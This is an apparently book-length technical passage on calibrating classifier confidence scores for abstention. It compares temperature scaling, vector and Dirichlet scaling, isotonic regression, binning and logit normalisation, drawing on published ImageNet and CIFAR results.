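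With four or more classes, raising the temperature T can swap the confidence ranking of two predictions and later swap it back. For example, a prediction whose top logit exceeds the other three by 0.1, 3 and 6 has lower confidence than one with gaps of 1, 1 and 8 at T = 1 (0.511 against 0.576), higher confidence at T = 2.5 (0.425 against 0.420), and lower confidence again at T = 20.

*Rethinking Calibration for Early-Exit Neural Networks* (2025) has a four-class example with three images, at temperatures of 0.3, 1 and 3. Adding a row for T = 0.1 shows how far the reordering can go:

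| Temperature | Image A | Image B | Image C | Order, most confident first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.765 | 0.997 | 0.896 | B, C, A |
| 0.3 | 0.594 | 0.771 | 0.575 | B, A, C |
| 1 | 0.450 | 0.400 | 0.380 | A, B, C |
| 3 | 0.328 | 0.296 | 0.299 | A, C, B |

The order at the highest temperature is the reverse of the order at the lowest. Image B ranks higher at low temperatures because its other three classes are equally likely and none is close to the top class. At high temperatures, image A ranks higher because two of its classes are very unlikely, even though it has a strong runner-up.

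*PAC Confidence Sets for Deep Neural Networks via Calibrated Prediction* (2020) noted that temperature scaling preserves the order of the labels for a single input but can change it across inputs, and found that calibrated networks produced smaller sets of candidate labels as a result. However, Cattelan and Silva note that temperature doesn't affect a ranking by the largest logit or by the margin between the top two logits, because it divides all these numbers by the same T.

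### How common the swaps are

Rabanser and Papernot derive the same formula but conclude that the swaps hardly matter. Each input's sum in the denominator changes smoothly with T, and two inputs swap only where their sums are equal, which happens at isolated temperatures if at all. They infer that temperature scaling can reorder only a "vanishingly small subset of inputs", those whose logits produce such an equality.

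Temperature scaling can change the confidence ranking of many pairs of predictions, even though very few pairs are exactly tied at any particular temperature. Two predictions swap places when their confidences cross anywhere between T = 1 and the fitted temperature, and they stay swapped unless they cross again.

Suppose half the inputs have the logits (−2, −3, −3) and half have (0, −0.1, −3). The maximum softmax probabilities of the two types cross only once, at T ≈ 1.72, but raising the temperature from 1.5 to 2 reverses the order of every pair made of one input of each type, which is half of all pairs. If the network is right on 60% of the first type and 50% of the second, its accuracy at 50% coverage falls from 60% to 50%.

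That population is contrived, but swaps are also common in more varied ones. Suppose there are three classes, and each input's two gaps are drawn independently from the same exponential distribution. The margin and the distance from the mean then rank exactly a quarter of all pairs in opposite orders, so by the three-class rule those pairs swap at some temperature. Only some of them would swap between T = 1 and a typical fitted value.

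The number of pairs that swap in a real network has to be measured, and the change in AUROC gives a lower bound. Temperature scaling doesn't change which predictions are right, so AUROC can change only if some pairs of a right and a wrong prediction change order.

Le-Coz and colleagues measured AUROC before and after temperature scaling. AUROC here is the share of pairs, each made of one right and one wrong prediction, in which the right prediction has the higher confidence. For a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, it rose from 0.805 to 0.859. At least 5.4% of the pairs must therefore have changed order, and the true share is higher if some pairs moved the other way.

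On CIFAR-100, the same study found almost no effect, with no AUROC changing by more than 0.001 across four convolutional networks. Rabanser and Papernot got a similar result in their own temperature experiments on CIFAR-100, where the selective classification gap hardly changed. This is not a general property of temperature scaling, since Cattelan and Silva also found a large effect on one ImageNet network and almost none on another.

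The number of classes may be part of the reason, since many unlikely classes can together lower the confidence. Suppose an ImageNet network gives one image a top logit that is 8 above each of the other 999. Each of those classes adds only 0.0003 to the softmax sum, relative to 1 for the top class, but together they bring the confidence down to 0.75. A second image has one class at a gap of 1.5 and 998 at a gap of 15, for a confidence of 0.82. At T = 0.5, the unlikely classes contribute almost nothing, so the first image's confidence rises above 0.999 while the second's rises to 0.95, and their order reverses. An underconfident network, which needs a temperature below 1, could have many such pairs. Le-Coz and colleagues describe their ResNet-50 as highly underconfident before calibration, which is consistent with this explanation, though they did not test it.

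### Vector, matrix and Dirichlet scaling

Temperature scaling treats all classes alike. If a network is overconfident about cats and underconfident about dogs, no single T can correct both. Vector scaling gives each class its own multiplier w_k and its own offset b_k:

p_k = softmax of (w_k · z_k + b_k)

Vector scaling replaces each logit z_k with w_k z_k + b_k. With K classes, it has 2K numbers to fit, which is done by minimising the negative log-likelihood on held-out data. Temperature scaling is the special case in which every w_k is 1/T and every b_k is zero. Matrix scaling replaces z with Wz + b, so each corrected logit can depend on all the original ones. The matrix W has K² entries, so a thousand classes require about a million fitted numbers. Guo and colleagues introduced all three forms in 2017.

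Dirichlet scaling, which Kull and colleagues proposed in 2019, applies a matrix to the logarithms of the probabilities:

p′ = softmax of (W · ln p + b)

The name comes from the assumption that, among inputs whose true class is k, the network's probability vectors follow a Dirichlet distribution, which is a distribution over lists of positive numbers that sum to 1. Its density is a product of powers of p₁, …, p_K, so by Bayes' rule the probability of class k is proportional to the exponential of a weighted sum of ln p₁, …, ln p_K plus a constant, which is the formula above. The fit usually includes a penalty on b and the off-diagonal entries of W because the method has as many parameters as matrix scaling.

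The two matrix methods are closely related, because ln p_k is the logit z_k minus a quantity that is the same for every class. In temperature scaling, that quantity cancels in the softmax, so logits and log-probabilities give the same result. For the other methods, the choice can matter in principle. Berta and colleagues compared both inputs for temperature, vector and matrix scaling on image classifiers and found that log-probabilities were never significantly worse, which is convenient when a model's logits are unavailable.

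Class-specific scaling can change both the order and the predicted class, even with two classes. Let d be the logit of class 1 minus that of class 2, and suppose the fit finds that class 1 needs an offset of −1:

| | d before | Prediction and confidence | d after | Prediction and confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First input | 2.0 | class 1, 0.88 | 1.0 | class 1, 0.73 |
| Second input | −1.5 | class 2, 0.82 | −2.5 | class 2, 0.92 |
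| Third input | 0.5 | class 1, 0.62 | −0.5 | class 2, 0.62 |

The first two inputs swap ranks, and the third gets a different predicted class. These changes improve both accuracy and ranking if the network favours class 1 too much, but make both worse if the offset comes from noise in a small held-out set.

The table also shows that the correction keeps the three inputs in the same order by probability of class 1, because it shifts every d by the same amount, but changes their order by confidence in the predicted class. Platt scaling, an older two-class method that replaces a score z with 1/(1 + exp(−(az + b))), behaves the same way unless b is zero. A paper may therefore correctly report that a correction did not affect the AUROC for telling positive cases from negative ones, even though it changed the order in which the system abstains.

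The choice of method also depends on what needs to be calibrated. Kumar, Liang and Ma (2019), in *Verified Uncertainty Calibration*, distinguish calibration error on the top class from calibration error averaged over all classes. They cite work in which vector scaling did better than temperature scaling on the per-class measure but worse on the top class. A system that abstains when its MSP is low uses only the top class's probability.

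### Isotonic regression

Isotonic regression assumes only that a higher score should not mean a lower chance of being right. Given held-out scores s_i and outcomes y_i (1 for right, 0 for wrong), it finds the non-decreasing function m that minimises

Σ_i (y_i − m(s_i))²

The solution is a step function that a simple procedure can find. The procedure sorts the predictions from lowest to highest score and starts with each outcome as its own step. Wherever a step is higher than the next one, it merges the two into a single step at the average of their outcomes. It repeats this until no step is higher than the next.

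Suppose ten held-out predictions, from least to most confident, have the outcomes 0, 1, 0, 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 1, 1. The second and third are out of order and merge into a step at 0.5. The fourth, fifth and sixth merge into a step at 0.67. The result is

0, 0.5, 0.5, 0.67, 0.67, 0.67, 1, 1, 1, 1

The fitted function never reverses the order of two scores, but it merged ten different scores into four levels. A threshold on the corrected score can therefore produce coverages of only 40%, 70%, 90% or 100%. The top level assigns a 100% chance of being right based on four right answers in a row, which is weak evidence and shows the risk of fitting to a small sample. *Condition-Stratified Robustness Analysis of Post-Hoc Calibration Methods for Probabilistic Classifiers* (2026) notes that isotonic regression is more flexible than temperature scaling but varies more when the calibration set is small.

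On the data used for fitting, the ties cannot lower AUROC, because the procedure merges only stretches of predictions whose order did not help separate the classes. In the example, AUROC rises from 0.81 to 0.88, counting each tied pair as half. On new data, the same ties can erase real differences.

The loss in AUROC is usually small. *What Confidence Routing Is Actually Doing* (2026) recalibrated the confidence that gpt-oss, an open-weight language model, assigned to 23,391 candidate answers to mathematics problems. Isotonic regression, tested on problems held out from each fit, cut the ECE from 0.278 to 0.008, while AUROC went from 0.721 to 0.720. Temperature scaling reduced the ECE only to 0.142, because its single parameter could not fit the shape of the error. According to the paper, the very low ECE is partly mechanical. Isotonic regression sets each score to an observed accuracy, and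 ECE compares scores with observed accuracies.

Everything above applies to a single score per prediction. With many classes, the traditional approach is one-versus-rest, which fits a separate function to each class's probability, applies all K functions to a new input, and rescales the results to sum to 1. Because each class has its own function, correction can change the prediction by giving a different class the largest probability.

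The rescaling also affects the order. Suppose two inputs fall on the same step for class k, which gives both a corrected probability of 0.6. If the other classes' corrected probabilities add up to 0.3 for the first input and 0.6 for the second, rescaling changes class k's probability to 0.67 and 0.50, respectively. *Beyond ECE* (2026) points out that the order then depends only on the other classes' scores, not on class k's original ranking. Strictly increasing functions without rescaling would preserve the order within each class, but they could still change it between inputs with different predicted classes.

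### Histogram binning

Histogram binning is the bluntest of the five methods. It divides the confidence range into B bins, of equal width or with equal numbers of held-out predictions, and replaces every confidence in a bin with the accuracy observed there:

g(s) = (right answers in the bin) / (predictions in the bin)

With ten bins, the corrected score can take at most ten values, because all predictions in a bin get the same score. If 60% of predictions fall in the top bin, an operator who can answer only 30% of inputs has to choose half of that bin arbitrarily.

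Binning destroys the order of predictions within each bin, and it can also reverse the order of two bins, because a higher bin need not have a higher measured accuracy. If two neighbouring bins have true accuracies of 0.80 and 0.85 and each contains 25 held-out examples, the measured accuracies come out in the wrong order about a quarter of the time. With 1,000 examples in each, this almost never happens. Rabanser and Papernot warn about the loss of order within bins, but elsewhere they group binning with isotonic regression as a correction that preserves the order and leaves the accepted set unchanged.

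Several later methods reduce the effect of these edges. Bayesian binning into quantiles averages over many binnings. Kumar and colleagues' hybrid fits a Platt curve before binning, which makes the values in sparse bins less noisy. Centred isotonic regression connects the centres of the steps with sloping lines, which avoids most ties. Beta calibration replaces the steps with a smooth three-parameter curve.

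### What happens with a thousand classes

The differences between the methods grow with the number of classes. Le-Coz and colleagues split ImageNet's 50,000 validation images into two halves, one for calibration and one for testing. One-versus-rest fits a separate function for each class, so each function has only 25 positive examples and 24,975 negative ones. Their alternative, top-versus-all, fits one function to the confidence in the predicted class, using whether the prediction was right or wrong as the label. If the classifier is 80% accurate, that function has 20,000 positive examples and 5,000 negative ones. Under top-versus-all, isotonic regression and binning don't change the predicted class, because they act after the network has chosen it.

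The evaluation covered 26 pretrained ImageNet classifiers and averaged results over five random splits. The ECE columns below show averages over each family of networks, and the AUROC columns show results for one network in each family.

| Correction | ECE, ResNets | ECE, ViTs | AUROC, ResNet-50 | AUROC, ViT-L/16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1526 | 0.0440 | 0.8053 | 0.8585 |
| Temperature | 0.0265 | 0.0409 | 0.8593 | 0.8616 |
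| Vector | 0.0277 | 0.0431 | 0.8560 | 0.8433 |
| Dirichlet | 0.0359 | 0.0431 | 0.8558 | 0.8432 |
| Isotonic, one-versus-rest | 0.0305 | 0.0360 | 0.8691 | 0.8697 |
| Isotonic, top-versus-all | 0.0079 | 0.0077 | 0.8049 | 0.8583 |
| Binning, one-versus-rest | 0.0749 | 0.0659 | 0.8363 | 0.8008 |
| Binning, top-versus-all | 0.0055 | 0.0052 | 0.7996 | 0.8485 |

Top-versus-all binning has the lowest ECE in both families, but it gives a lower AUROC than no correction on all 26 networks. The drop was much larger on CIFAR-10, where a ResNet-50's AUROC fell from 0.921 to 0.847. Networks trained on CIFAR-10 make few mistakes, so most of their confidences probably fall into the top bin, where binning cannot separate them.

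The top-versus-all form of isotonic regression changed AUROC by less than 0.001 on both networks in the table, as expected for a function that never reverses the order. Beta calibration is an even cleaner test because it has no steps. Applied to the confidence alone, it left AUROC unchanged to four decimal places on all 26 networks.

One-versus-rest isotonic regression has the highest AUROC in the table, but it also changes some predictions, and Le-Coz and colleagues report that one-versus-rest fitting often lowers accuracy. AUROC doesn't penalize the additional errors, and it can even rise if they have low confidence. Only a risk-coverage curve for the recalibrated classifier would show whether the method helps abstention.

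In this study, vector scaling raised AUROC on 16 of the 26 ImageNet networks and lowered it on 10. Dirichlet scaling raised it on 11, lowered it on 14 and left one unchanged. These comparisons are imperfect because both methods can change predictions. Rabanser and Papernot cite the study as evidence that vector scaling, Dirichlet scaling and binning "consistently degrade" AUROC, and advise against all three, but the results don't support that claim for vector or Dirichlet scaling. A better reason to avoid vector scaling on ImageNet is that temperature scaling, with a single parameter, had the higher AUROC on 21 of the 26 networks.

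Overfitting explains much of this. Vector scaling on ImageNet fits 2,000 parameters to 25,000 examples, and Le-Coz and colleagues found that its ECE on test images rose as fitting continued. Adding a penalty on multipliers far from 1 and switching to the yes-or-no loss reduced the ResNets' average ECE from 0.0277 to 0.0167. For a ResNet-101, this version outperformed temperature scaling with the same loss once the calibration set had about 15,000 images.

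Dirichlet scaling sometimes failed. On CLIP, a family of models that match images to text descriptions, it raised the average ECE from 0.02 to 0.32 because the optimisation diverged in some cases. On ImageNet-21K, which has 10,450 classes, a full matrix has 109 million entries, and the ECE of a MobileNetV3 rose from 0.12 to 0.59. Vector scaling, helped by a calibration set of 261,250 images, reduced the same network's ECE to 0.025, while temperature scaling reduced it only to 0.087. Temperature scaling also increased the ECE of a vision transformer on the same dataset from 0.063 to 0.089, so even the safest method needs to be checked on separate data.

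Based on these results, Le-Coz and colleagues recommend top-versus-all binning for calibration, and temperature scaling or isotonic regression when the application has to rank predictions. Two years later, however, *CalArena* found that smooth corrections outperformed binning across nearly 2,000 combinations of model and dataset, and that problems with many classes needed methods designed for them.

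Part of the disagreement comes from the measure. *CalArena* ranks methods by the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probabilities and the outcomes, which penalises a correction for discarding information. If a bin mixes equal numbers of predictions that are right 70% and 90% of the time, giving them all a score of 0.8 produces perfect calibration and an ECE of zero. The Brier score for whether each prediction is right is then 0.16, but separate scores of 0.7 and 0.9 would lower it to 0.15. Berta and colleagues also applied binning to multiclass problems one class at a time, the form that did badly in the 2024 study. Only 41 of their experiments used image classifiers and the rest used tabular data, so the benchmark is weaker evidence about networks like those in the table.

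When a correction changes only the confidence in the predicted class, a system can have both good calibration and a fine-grained order by keeping two scores. It uses the original score to decide which inputs to answer and shows the corrected one to the person reading the answer. Ties in the corrected score then don't affect which inputs the system answers, because the original score still separates the tied predictions. The operator can also choose a temperature, or an entirely different score, for its risk-coverage curve, then use isotonic regression to turn the result into a probability.

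## Choosing and tuning a confidence score for abstention

The easiest way to improve a confidence score for abstention is to keep the maximum softmax probability (MSP) and change the temperature. The alternatives are to apply a different formula to the same logits, add a second model that predicts errors, or retrain the network. Even for changing the temperature, published findings seem to contradict each other.

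### Conflicting findings about calibration and abstention

According to Cattelan and Silva, Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv (2023) found that temperature scaling improved abstention for some of the 523 ImageNet classifiers they studied and made it worse for others. Zhu, Cheng and colleagues found in *Rethinking Confidence Calibration for Failure Prediction* (2022) that several methods known for improving calibration made networks' errors harder to detect. Rabanser and Papernot (2025) reported that temperature scaling on CIFAR-100 reduced the ECE but hardly changed the selective classification gap, the shortfall from a perfect ordering.

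Part of the conflict disappears once we look at which methods each study tested. The five in Zhu and colleagues' comparison all change how the network learns:

- Mixup trains on blends of two images and their labels.
- Label smoothing moves a little of the target probability from the true class to the others.
- Focal loss gives less weight to examples the network already classifies well.
- Class-wise self-distillation pushes the network towards similar outputs for images of the same class.
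- An L1 penalty keeps the logits small.

Each method produces a new network with different logits and different mistakes, so the results are weak evidence about the effect of dividing a finished network's logits by the temperature T.

The supplement to the paper has 33 comparisons between those training methods and ordinary training, across seven combinations of network and dataset. Their average AUROC for detecting errors was lower in all 33, although a few of the differences are smaller than the variation between training runs. For a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, AUROC was 0.865 with ordinary training, 0.863 with mixup, 0.857 with label smoothing and 0.849 with focal loss.

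Label smoothing can worsen AURC even when it doesn't lower accuracy. For a MobileNet on CIFAR-10, it raised AURC by about half, from 0.0097 to 0.0145. The difference between AURC and E-AURC depends only on the error rate, so we can calculate that the error rate was about 7.6% with ordinary training and 7.2% with label smoothing. The smoothed network made slightly fewer mistakes, so its AURC rose because its confidence score was much worse at identifying them.

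However, calibration can improve without damaging the ranking. Zhu and colleagues propose a training method that looks for flat minima, where small changes to the weights barely affect the loss. At each step, it moves the weights a short way in the direction that raises the loss most, computes the gradient there, and applies that gradient to the original weights. Late in training, it also averages the weights from successive checkpoints. For a ResNet-50 on Tiny-ImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet, this reduced ECE from 0.101 to 0.049, raised AUROC from 0.862 to 0.877, and reduced AURC from 0.119 to 0.098.

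The number of classes may help explain the two findings about temperature scaling, since a temperature can reorder predictions more when many unlikely classes share the remaining probability. But all the ImageNet classifiers in the 2023 study had the same thousand classes, and temperature scaling still helped some and hurt others. Differences between models must therefore matter too, and Cattelan and Silva's experiments show how much.

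### Six scores from the same logits

Cattelan and Silva wanted to find the best score that anyone can compute from the logits of a finished network. They started with six that have no settings to tune:

| Score | How to compute it |
|---|---|
| MSP | Largest probability |
| Softmax margin | Largest probability minus the second largest |
| Max logit | Largest logit |
| Logits margin | Largest logit minus the second largest |
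| Negative entropy | Σ p_k · ln p_k |
| Negative Gini index | Σ p_k² − 1 |

Some of these scores are old. Le Cun and colleagues used the logits margin in 1990 to decide which handwritten zip codes a network should reject. Others have reappeared under new names. DOCTOR, a 2021 error-detection method, has two versions that use only the softmax outputs. Cattelan and Silva show that the first ranks predictions exactly as the Gini index does, and the second exactly as the MSP does. The DOCTOR paper nevertheless reported different results for its second version and the MSP. Cattelan and Silva suspect numerical imprecision, because that paper evaluated only a limited number of thresholds.

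If the softmax outputs were the true class probabilities, no other score could beat the MSP. In a real network they aren't, so any of the six scores could be the best.

### Normalising the logits

Cattelan and Silva also transform the logits before computing a score. One transformation is temperature scaling, with T chosen to minimise either the negative log-likelihood or AURC. The other is p-norm normalisation. It subtracts the mean logit μ from every logit and divides the results by a measure of their overall size:

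z′_k = (z_k − μ) / (τ · ‖z − μ‖_p), where ‖v‖_p = (|v₁|^p + … + |v_K|^p)^(1/p)

Here p sets how strongly the largest logits dominate the measure of size, and τ is a temperature. If the score is the largest normalised logit, τ divides every score by the same number and has no effect on the order. The score is then

g(x) = (z_top − μ) / ‖z − μ‖_p

Doubling all of an input's centred logits leaves g unchanged. Normalisation in effect gives each input its own temperature, whereas ordinary temperature scaling uses the same T for every input.

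Normalisation reverses the order of the two images in the earlier thousand-class example. The first, with no close rival to its top class, had an MSP of 0.75. The second, with a rival only 1.5 below the top logit, had an MSP of 0.82. With p = 5, their normalised scores are 1.00 and 0.91. In both images, the unlikely classes have logits very close to the mean, so they are nearly zero after centring and negligible when raised to the fifth power. The close rival in the second image still adds to the norm, which lowers that image's score.

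The value of p matters because a thousand small logits can add up. Suppose the top logit is 10 above the mean and the other 999 are each about 1 above or below it. With p = 2, the norm is about 33 and the score is 0.30, so the unlikely classes mostly determine the score. With p = 5, the norm is 10.02 and the score is 0.998. As p grows further, the ranking gets closer to one based on the ratio of the runner-up's centred logit to the top one's, unless some very negative logit is larger in size than the runner-up's. At a low temperature, the ranking similarly gets closer to one based on the difference between the top two logits.

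There is also an exact link between the two transformations:

MSP(z/T)^T = exp(z_top) / ‖exp(z)‖_{1/T}

Raising a positive score to the power T doesn't change how it ranks predictions, so ranking by the MSP at temperature T is the same as normalising exp(z), instead of z, with p = 1/T. Cattelan and Silva argue that it is better to leave out the exponential. T may have to be so low to make a thousand unlikely classes negligible in the softmax that serious rivals become negligible too. The centred logits of unlikely classes are already close to zero, so normalising the logits directly can discount those classes while still counting the rivals.

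Centring also removes the constant by which log-probabilities differ from logits, so an operator who can see all K probabilities but not the logits can compute the same score from ln p_k.

### How to tune it

AURC depends on the order of predictions, so it jumps when two of them swap and otherwise stays constant. It has no useful gradient, and Cattelan and Silva use a grid search instead:

1. Run the network on labelled held-out data and store the logits.
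2. Subtract the mean from each input's logits.
3. Compute g for every whole number p from 0 to 10, and the AURC that each p gives. For p = 0, their code replaces the norm with the sum of the nonzero values.
4. Keep the p with the lowest AURC.
5. Compute the AURC of the plain MSP on the same data, and go back to the MSP if the new score is no better.

Step 5, the MSP fallback, ensures that the chosen score is never worse than the MSP on data of the same kind, provided there is enough tuning data. With little data, the comparison can pick the wrong score.

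Scores that use the softmax also need a temperature. The search covers values from 0.01 to 3 in steps of 0.01, which makes 300 candidates for each p, or 3,300 in total, compared with 11 for the largest normalised logit. A longer list of candidates gives more chances to pick one that looks good by luck, especially on a small tuning set. The average reduction in NAURC (0 for a perfect ordering, 1 for a random one) shows the effect across 84 ImageNet classifiers:

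| Score | 5,000 tuning images | 1,000 | 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest normalised logit, p tuned | 0.069 | 0.068 | 0.067 |
| MSP of normalised logits, p and τ tuned | 0.068 | 0.064 | 0.058 |
| MSP, T fitted to AURC | 0.058 | 0.056 | 0.052 |
| Logits margin, nothing tuned | 0.055 | 0.055 | 0.055 |
| MSP, T fitted to likelihood | 0.037 | 0.037 | 0.036 |

Five hundred images is half an image per class, and on CIFAR-100 fewer than 100 images were enough to get close to the best result. Tuning p for each model makes little difference, since fixing it at 5 or 6 for all 84 models gave an average reduction of 0.068. Fixing it at 2, the value earlier work had used to normalise logits during training, gave only 0.015.

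These averages are slightly optimistic because they count any increase, or any reduction below 0.01, on the test images as zero, as if the operator always knew when to fall back to the MSP. The logits margin needs no tuning, but deciding whether to use it instead of the MSP still requires labelled data.

### Results on 84 ImageNet classifiers

The 84 classifiers came from two public collections of pretrained models. Cattelan and Silva split ImageNet's 50,000 validation images at random into 5,000 for tuning and 45,000 for testing, and averaged the results over ten splits. They examined two networks in detail, EfficientNet-V2-XL and VGG16. EfficientNet-V2-XL had the worst AUROC of all the models in the 2023 study, despite its high accuracy. VGG16 is older and less accurate, but its MSP already ranked predictions well.

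| Score | NAURC, EfficientNet-V2-XL | NAURC, VGG16 |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | 0.440 | 0.184 |
| MSP, T fitted to likelihood | 0.351 | 0.185 |
| MSP, T fitted to AURC | 0.196 | 0.184 |
| MSP of normalised logits | 0.173 | 0.184 |
| Logits margin | 0.194 | 0.205 |
| Max logit | 0.768 | 0.338 |
| Largest normalised logit | 0.169 | 0.202 |

For EfficientNet-V2-XL, choosing the temperature that maximises the likelihood gives about a third of the improvement available from tuning temperature alone. Choosing the temperature to minimise AURC gives the rest. Using the largest normalised logit as the confidence score works better still, reducing NAURC by 62% and raising AUROC from 0.773 to 0.874. After tuning, the network can classify 55.3% of the images with a 2% error rate, which it could not achieve at any coverage before.

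For VGG16, no score in the table improves meaningfully on the MSP, and several are clearly worse. Both networks classify images into the same 1,000 classes, so the number of classes cannot explain the difference. A study of temperature scaling could find a large benefit or none, depending on which of the two networks it used. Improvements are also possible on CIFAR-100, where normalisation reduced selective risk for a VGG19.

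EfficientNet-V2-XL is an extreme case of a common problem. At least one method clearly improved on the MSP for 58 of the 84 classifiers, and for the other 26 the MSP was already as good as any method tested. The methods mostly helped the same models, which suggests they were correcting the same fault.

Tuning the confidence score can also change which model is best for abstention. Before tuning, some of the more accurate networks had scores that were worse at separating errors from correct predictions, so a less accurate network could be the better choice. After tuning, the 84 models ranked almost the same by AURC as by accuracy. An operator who tunes each ImageNet model's score before comparing them will therefore usually find that the most accurate model is also the best for abstention.

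A score with a lower NAURC is not necessarily a better-calibrated probability. Fitting the temperature to likelihood gave the best calibration but improved abstention only slightly. The MSP of normalised logits improved abstention substantially, but did not significantly improve calibration and sometimes harmed it.

### Why some networks rank their errors badly

Cattelan and Silva first suspected overconfidence. If training had made the logits too large for some kinds of input, large logits would indicate overfitting, and dividing the logits by their size would lower confidence where errors were more likely.

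The experiments contradicted this explanation. Models with very high MSPs tended to have good rankings, and the models that tuning improved had more moderate MSPs. The problem seems to be underconfidence, specifically too much probability on implausible classes.

This effect was large in EfficientNet-B3, where the classes ranked 100th and below together contributed about twice as much as the runner-up to the sum that lowers the MSP. After tuning the temperature for abstention, they contributed 0.005 times as much as the runner-up, and with normalisation 0.024 times. The raw MSP therefore mostly reflected probability spread over hundreds of irrelevant classes.

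This may also reconcile the findings about temperature. The best temperature for abstention was generally between 0 and 1, which reduces the influence of unlikely classes. Calibrating an underconfident network also requires a temperature below 1, so it moves the temperature in the direction that helps abstention. Calibrating an overconfident network requires a temperature above 1, which gives unlikely classes more influence. In *Revisiting Reweighted Risk for Calibration*, four networks trained on CIFAR-100 with the ordinary loss had fitted temperatures between 1.13 and 1.37. Temperature scaling should improve calibration in networks like these but do little else, as Rabanser and Papernot found on CIFAR-100. None of these studies tested this explanation directly.

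Cattelan and Silva name label smoothing and mixup as likely causes of the underconfidence, but did not test either. Both are common in modern training recipes, and both did worse than ordinary training in Zhu and colleagues' comparison. For label smoothing, the training loss may explain why.

With smoothing strength ε, the target probability is 1 − ε for the true class and ε/(K − 1) for each of the others. Each training step lowers a logit in proportion to the network's probability for that class minus the target. If the predicted class is right, smoothing pushes its logit down by an extra ε. If it is wrong, smoothing pushes the logit up by ε/(K − 1). For inputs on which the network is right with probability η, the average extra push downwards is

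ε · (K · η − 1) / (K − 1)

The amount by which label smoothing lowers the target probability of the predicted class grows with η, the probability that the prediction is correct. With a thousand classes and ε = 0.05, the reduction is 0.0495 for inputs the network gets right 99% of the time and 0.025 for those it gets right half the time. Smoothing therefore lowers confidence most on the predictions most likely to be correct. Xia and colleagues gave this explanation at ICLR 2025 and reported that normalising the logits after training can recover the selective prediction performance lost to smoothing.

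A network that fitted the smoothed targets perfectly would still rank inputs correctly, because its top probability would rise with the true one, but confident predictions would differ very little. True probabilities of 0.999 and 0.99 would become 0.949 and 0.941. The gap between them in log-odds would shrink from 2.3 to 0.16, so a fitting error about a fourteenth the size of the one needed without smoothing could reverse their order.

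The 84 classifiers all date from 2024 or earlier, but Hekler and colleagues reported underconfident networks in 2025, which suggests that the problem persists. Underconfidence does not always harm the ranking, so an operator still has to check on held-out data whether tuning helps a particular network.

### Training a second model to predict errors

A learned correctness head is a second model that predicts whether the classifier's answer is right. It usually takes features from inside the network, so it can use information that the logits no longer contain, and it can rank predictions in any order. Rabanser and Papernot report that, among the calibrators they tested, only those using such features meaningfully improved the ranking.

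The main difficulty is finding enough errors to learn from. ConfidNet, a head that Corbière and colleagues introduced in 2019, learns from the mistakes a classifier makes on its training data. Zhu and colleagues point out that this can't work for a network that classifies nearly all its training examples correctly. Their flat-minima method did better than ConfidNet on both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, using VGG16 and following the original ConfidNet set-up.

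Held-out data supplies new errors, but not many. If the classifier is 95% accurate, 5,000 held-out images contain only 250 errors, which is plenty for choosing among 11 values of p but too few for training a large head.

Some methods train the classifier and the head together. Feng and colleagues (2023), cited by Cattelan and Silva, found that for some of the leading methods of this kind, abstention improved when they trained the network as intended but then discarded the confidence output and used the MSP. Training with the confidence output had apparently helped the classifier learn, but that output was not the best score to use afterwards. Someone comparing a learned head with the MSP of an ordinary network could therefore credit the head with a benefit that came from training.

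A head can also do harm if its output overwrites the classifier's probabilities. *Revisiting Reweighted Risk for Calibration* tested MetaAcc, a post-hoc method by Ma and Blaschko that uses a second model to distinguish right answers from wrong ones. For a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100, MetaAcc reduced the ECE from 0.097 to 0.007, but accuracy fell from 77.5% to 40.3%. The construction behind the method gives every class the same probability when the second model expects an error, which discards the classifier's answer even if it was correct. A selective classifier could instead abstain in these cases, and the person who takes over could still see the network's prediction.

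### Training on AURC itself

Training the whole network to minimise AURC is difficult, again because ranks change in jumps. *Revisiting Reweighted Risk for Calibration* uses SoftRank to replace each whole-number rank with a smooth approximation, so that a small change in confidence changes the rank slightly and training has a gradient.

For a batch of n examples, let ℓ_i be the ordinary loss on example i and r_i its confidence rank, where n is the most confident. The new loss is

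L = (1 − λ) · (1/n) · Σ ℓ_i + λ · (1/n) · Σ −ln(1 − r_i/(n + 1)) · ℓ_i

The first part is ordinary training, and the second estimates AURC using ℓ_i instead of a count of errors. The number λ balances the two, and the main experiments set it to 0.5.

In a batch of 128, the second part gives the most confident example a weight of 4.86 and the least confident a weight of 0.008. At λ = 0.5 the combined weights are 2.93 and 0.50, so the network still learns from hard examples, whereas at λ = 1 it learns almost nothing from them.

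That probably explains why training on AURC alone can fail. With a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100 and ranks close to the true ones, accuracy was 25.2% at λ = 1 and 64.2% at λ = 0.5. Smoothing the ranks more, which also makes the weights more even, raised accuracy at λ = 1 to 70.6%.

With suitable smoothing, pure AURC training reduced AURC. The lowest AURC was 0.91 at λ = 1, with 68.7% accuracy, and 1.42 at λ = 0.5, with 71.5% accuracy. An average of error rates can't exceed 1, so these values must be based on the training loss. They show that the optimisation works, but an operator can't use them to work out how many accepted answers would be wrong.

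The main comparisons with other losses concern calibration, and the gains over ordinary training are small. On CIFAR-100, a ResNet-50's ECE was 0.097 with the ordinary loss and between 0.089 and 0.094 with the three AURC versions, which rank examples by different confidence scores. The ordinary loss gave a lower class-by-class calibration error than all three for a PreResNet-56 on CIFAR-10.

The theory behind the method also has a flaw. The paper states that a classifier's ECE can never be lower than its error rate divided by the number of classes. But the classifier in the earlier example, which gives every input a confidence of 0.8, has an ECE of zero and an error rate of 20%. The bound does hold if every prediction gets its own bin, but the measure then compares each confidence with a single right or wrong answer. This rewards separating right answers from wrong ones, which isn't calibration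 in the usual sense.

Training on AURC also requires a full training run for each setting, whereas a grid search over p needs only stored logits from a few hundred labelled images. For an operator who already has a trained classifier, the evidence better supports tuning the score first.

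## Ensembles, dropout and variational learning

A score computed from one network's logits cannot distinguish two inputs that produce the same logits. The same network, retrained from a different random initialization, may give those two inputs quite different logits. Bayesian methods, and several related methods that need less computation, use this disagreement between networks by averaging the predictions of many plausible sets of weights.

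### Averaging over plausible weights

Bayesian learning starts with a prior p(w), a distribution over the network's weights w before any training. The training data D turn the prior into a posterior:

p(w | D) ∝ p(D | w) · p(w)

The posterior is high for weights that fit the data well and that the prior does not rule out. An ideal classifier would average its predictions over the whole posterior. A practical one averages over M sets of weights w₁, …, w_M:

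p(y | x, D) = ∫ p(y | x, w) · p(w | D) dw ≈ (1/M) · Σ_m p(y | x, w_m)

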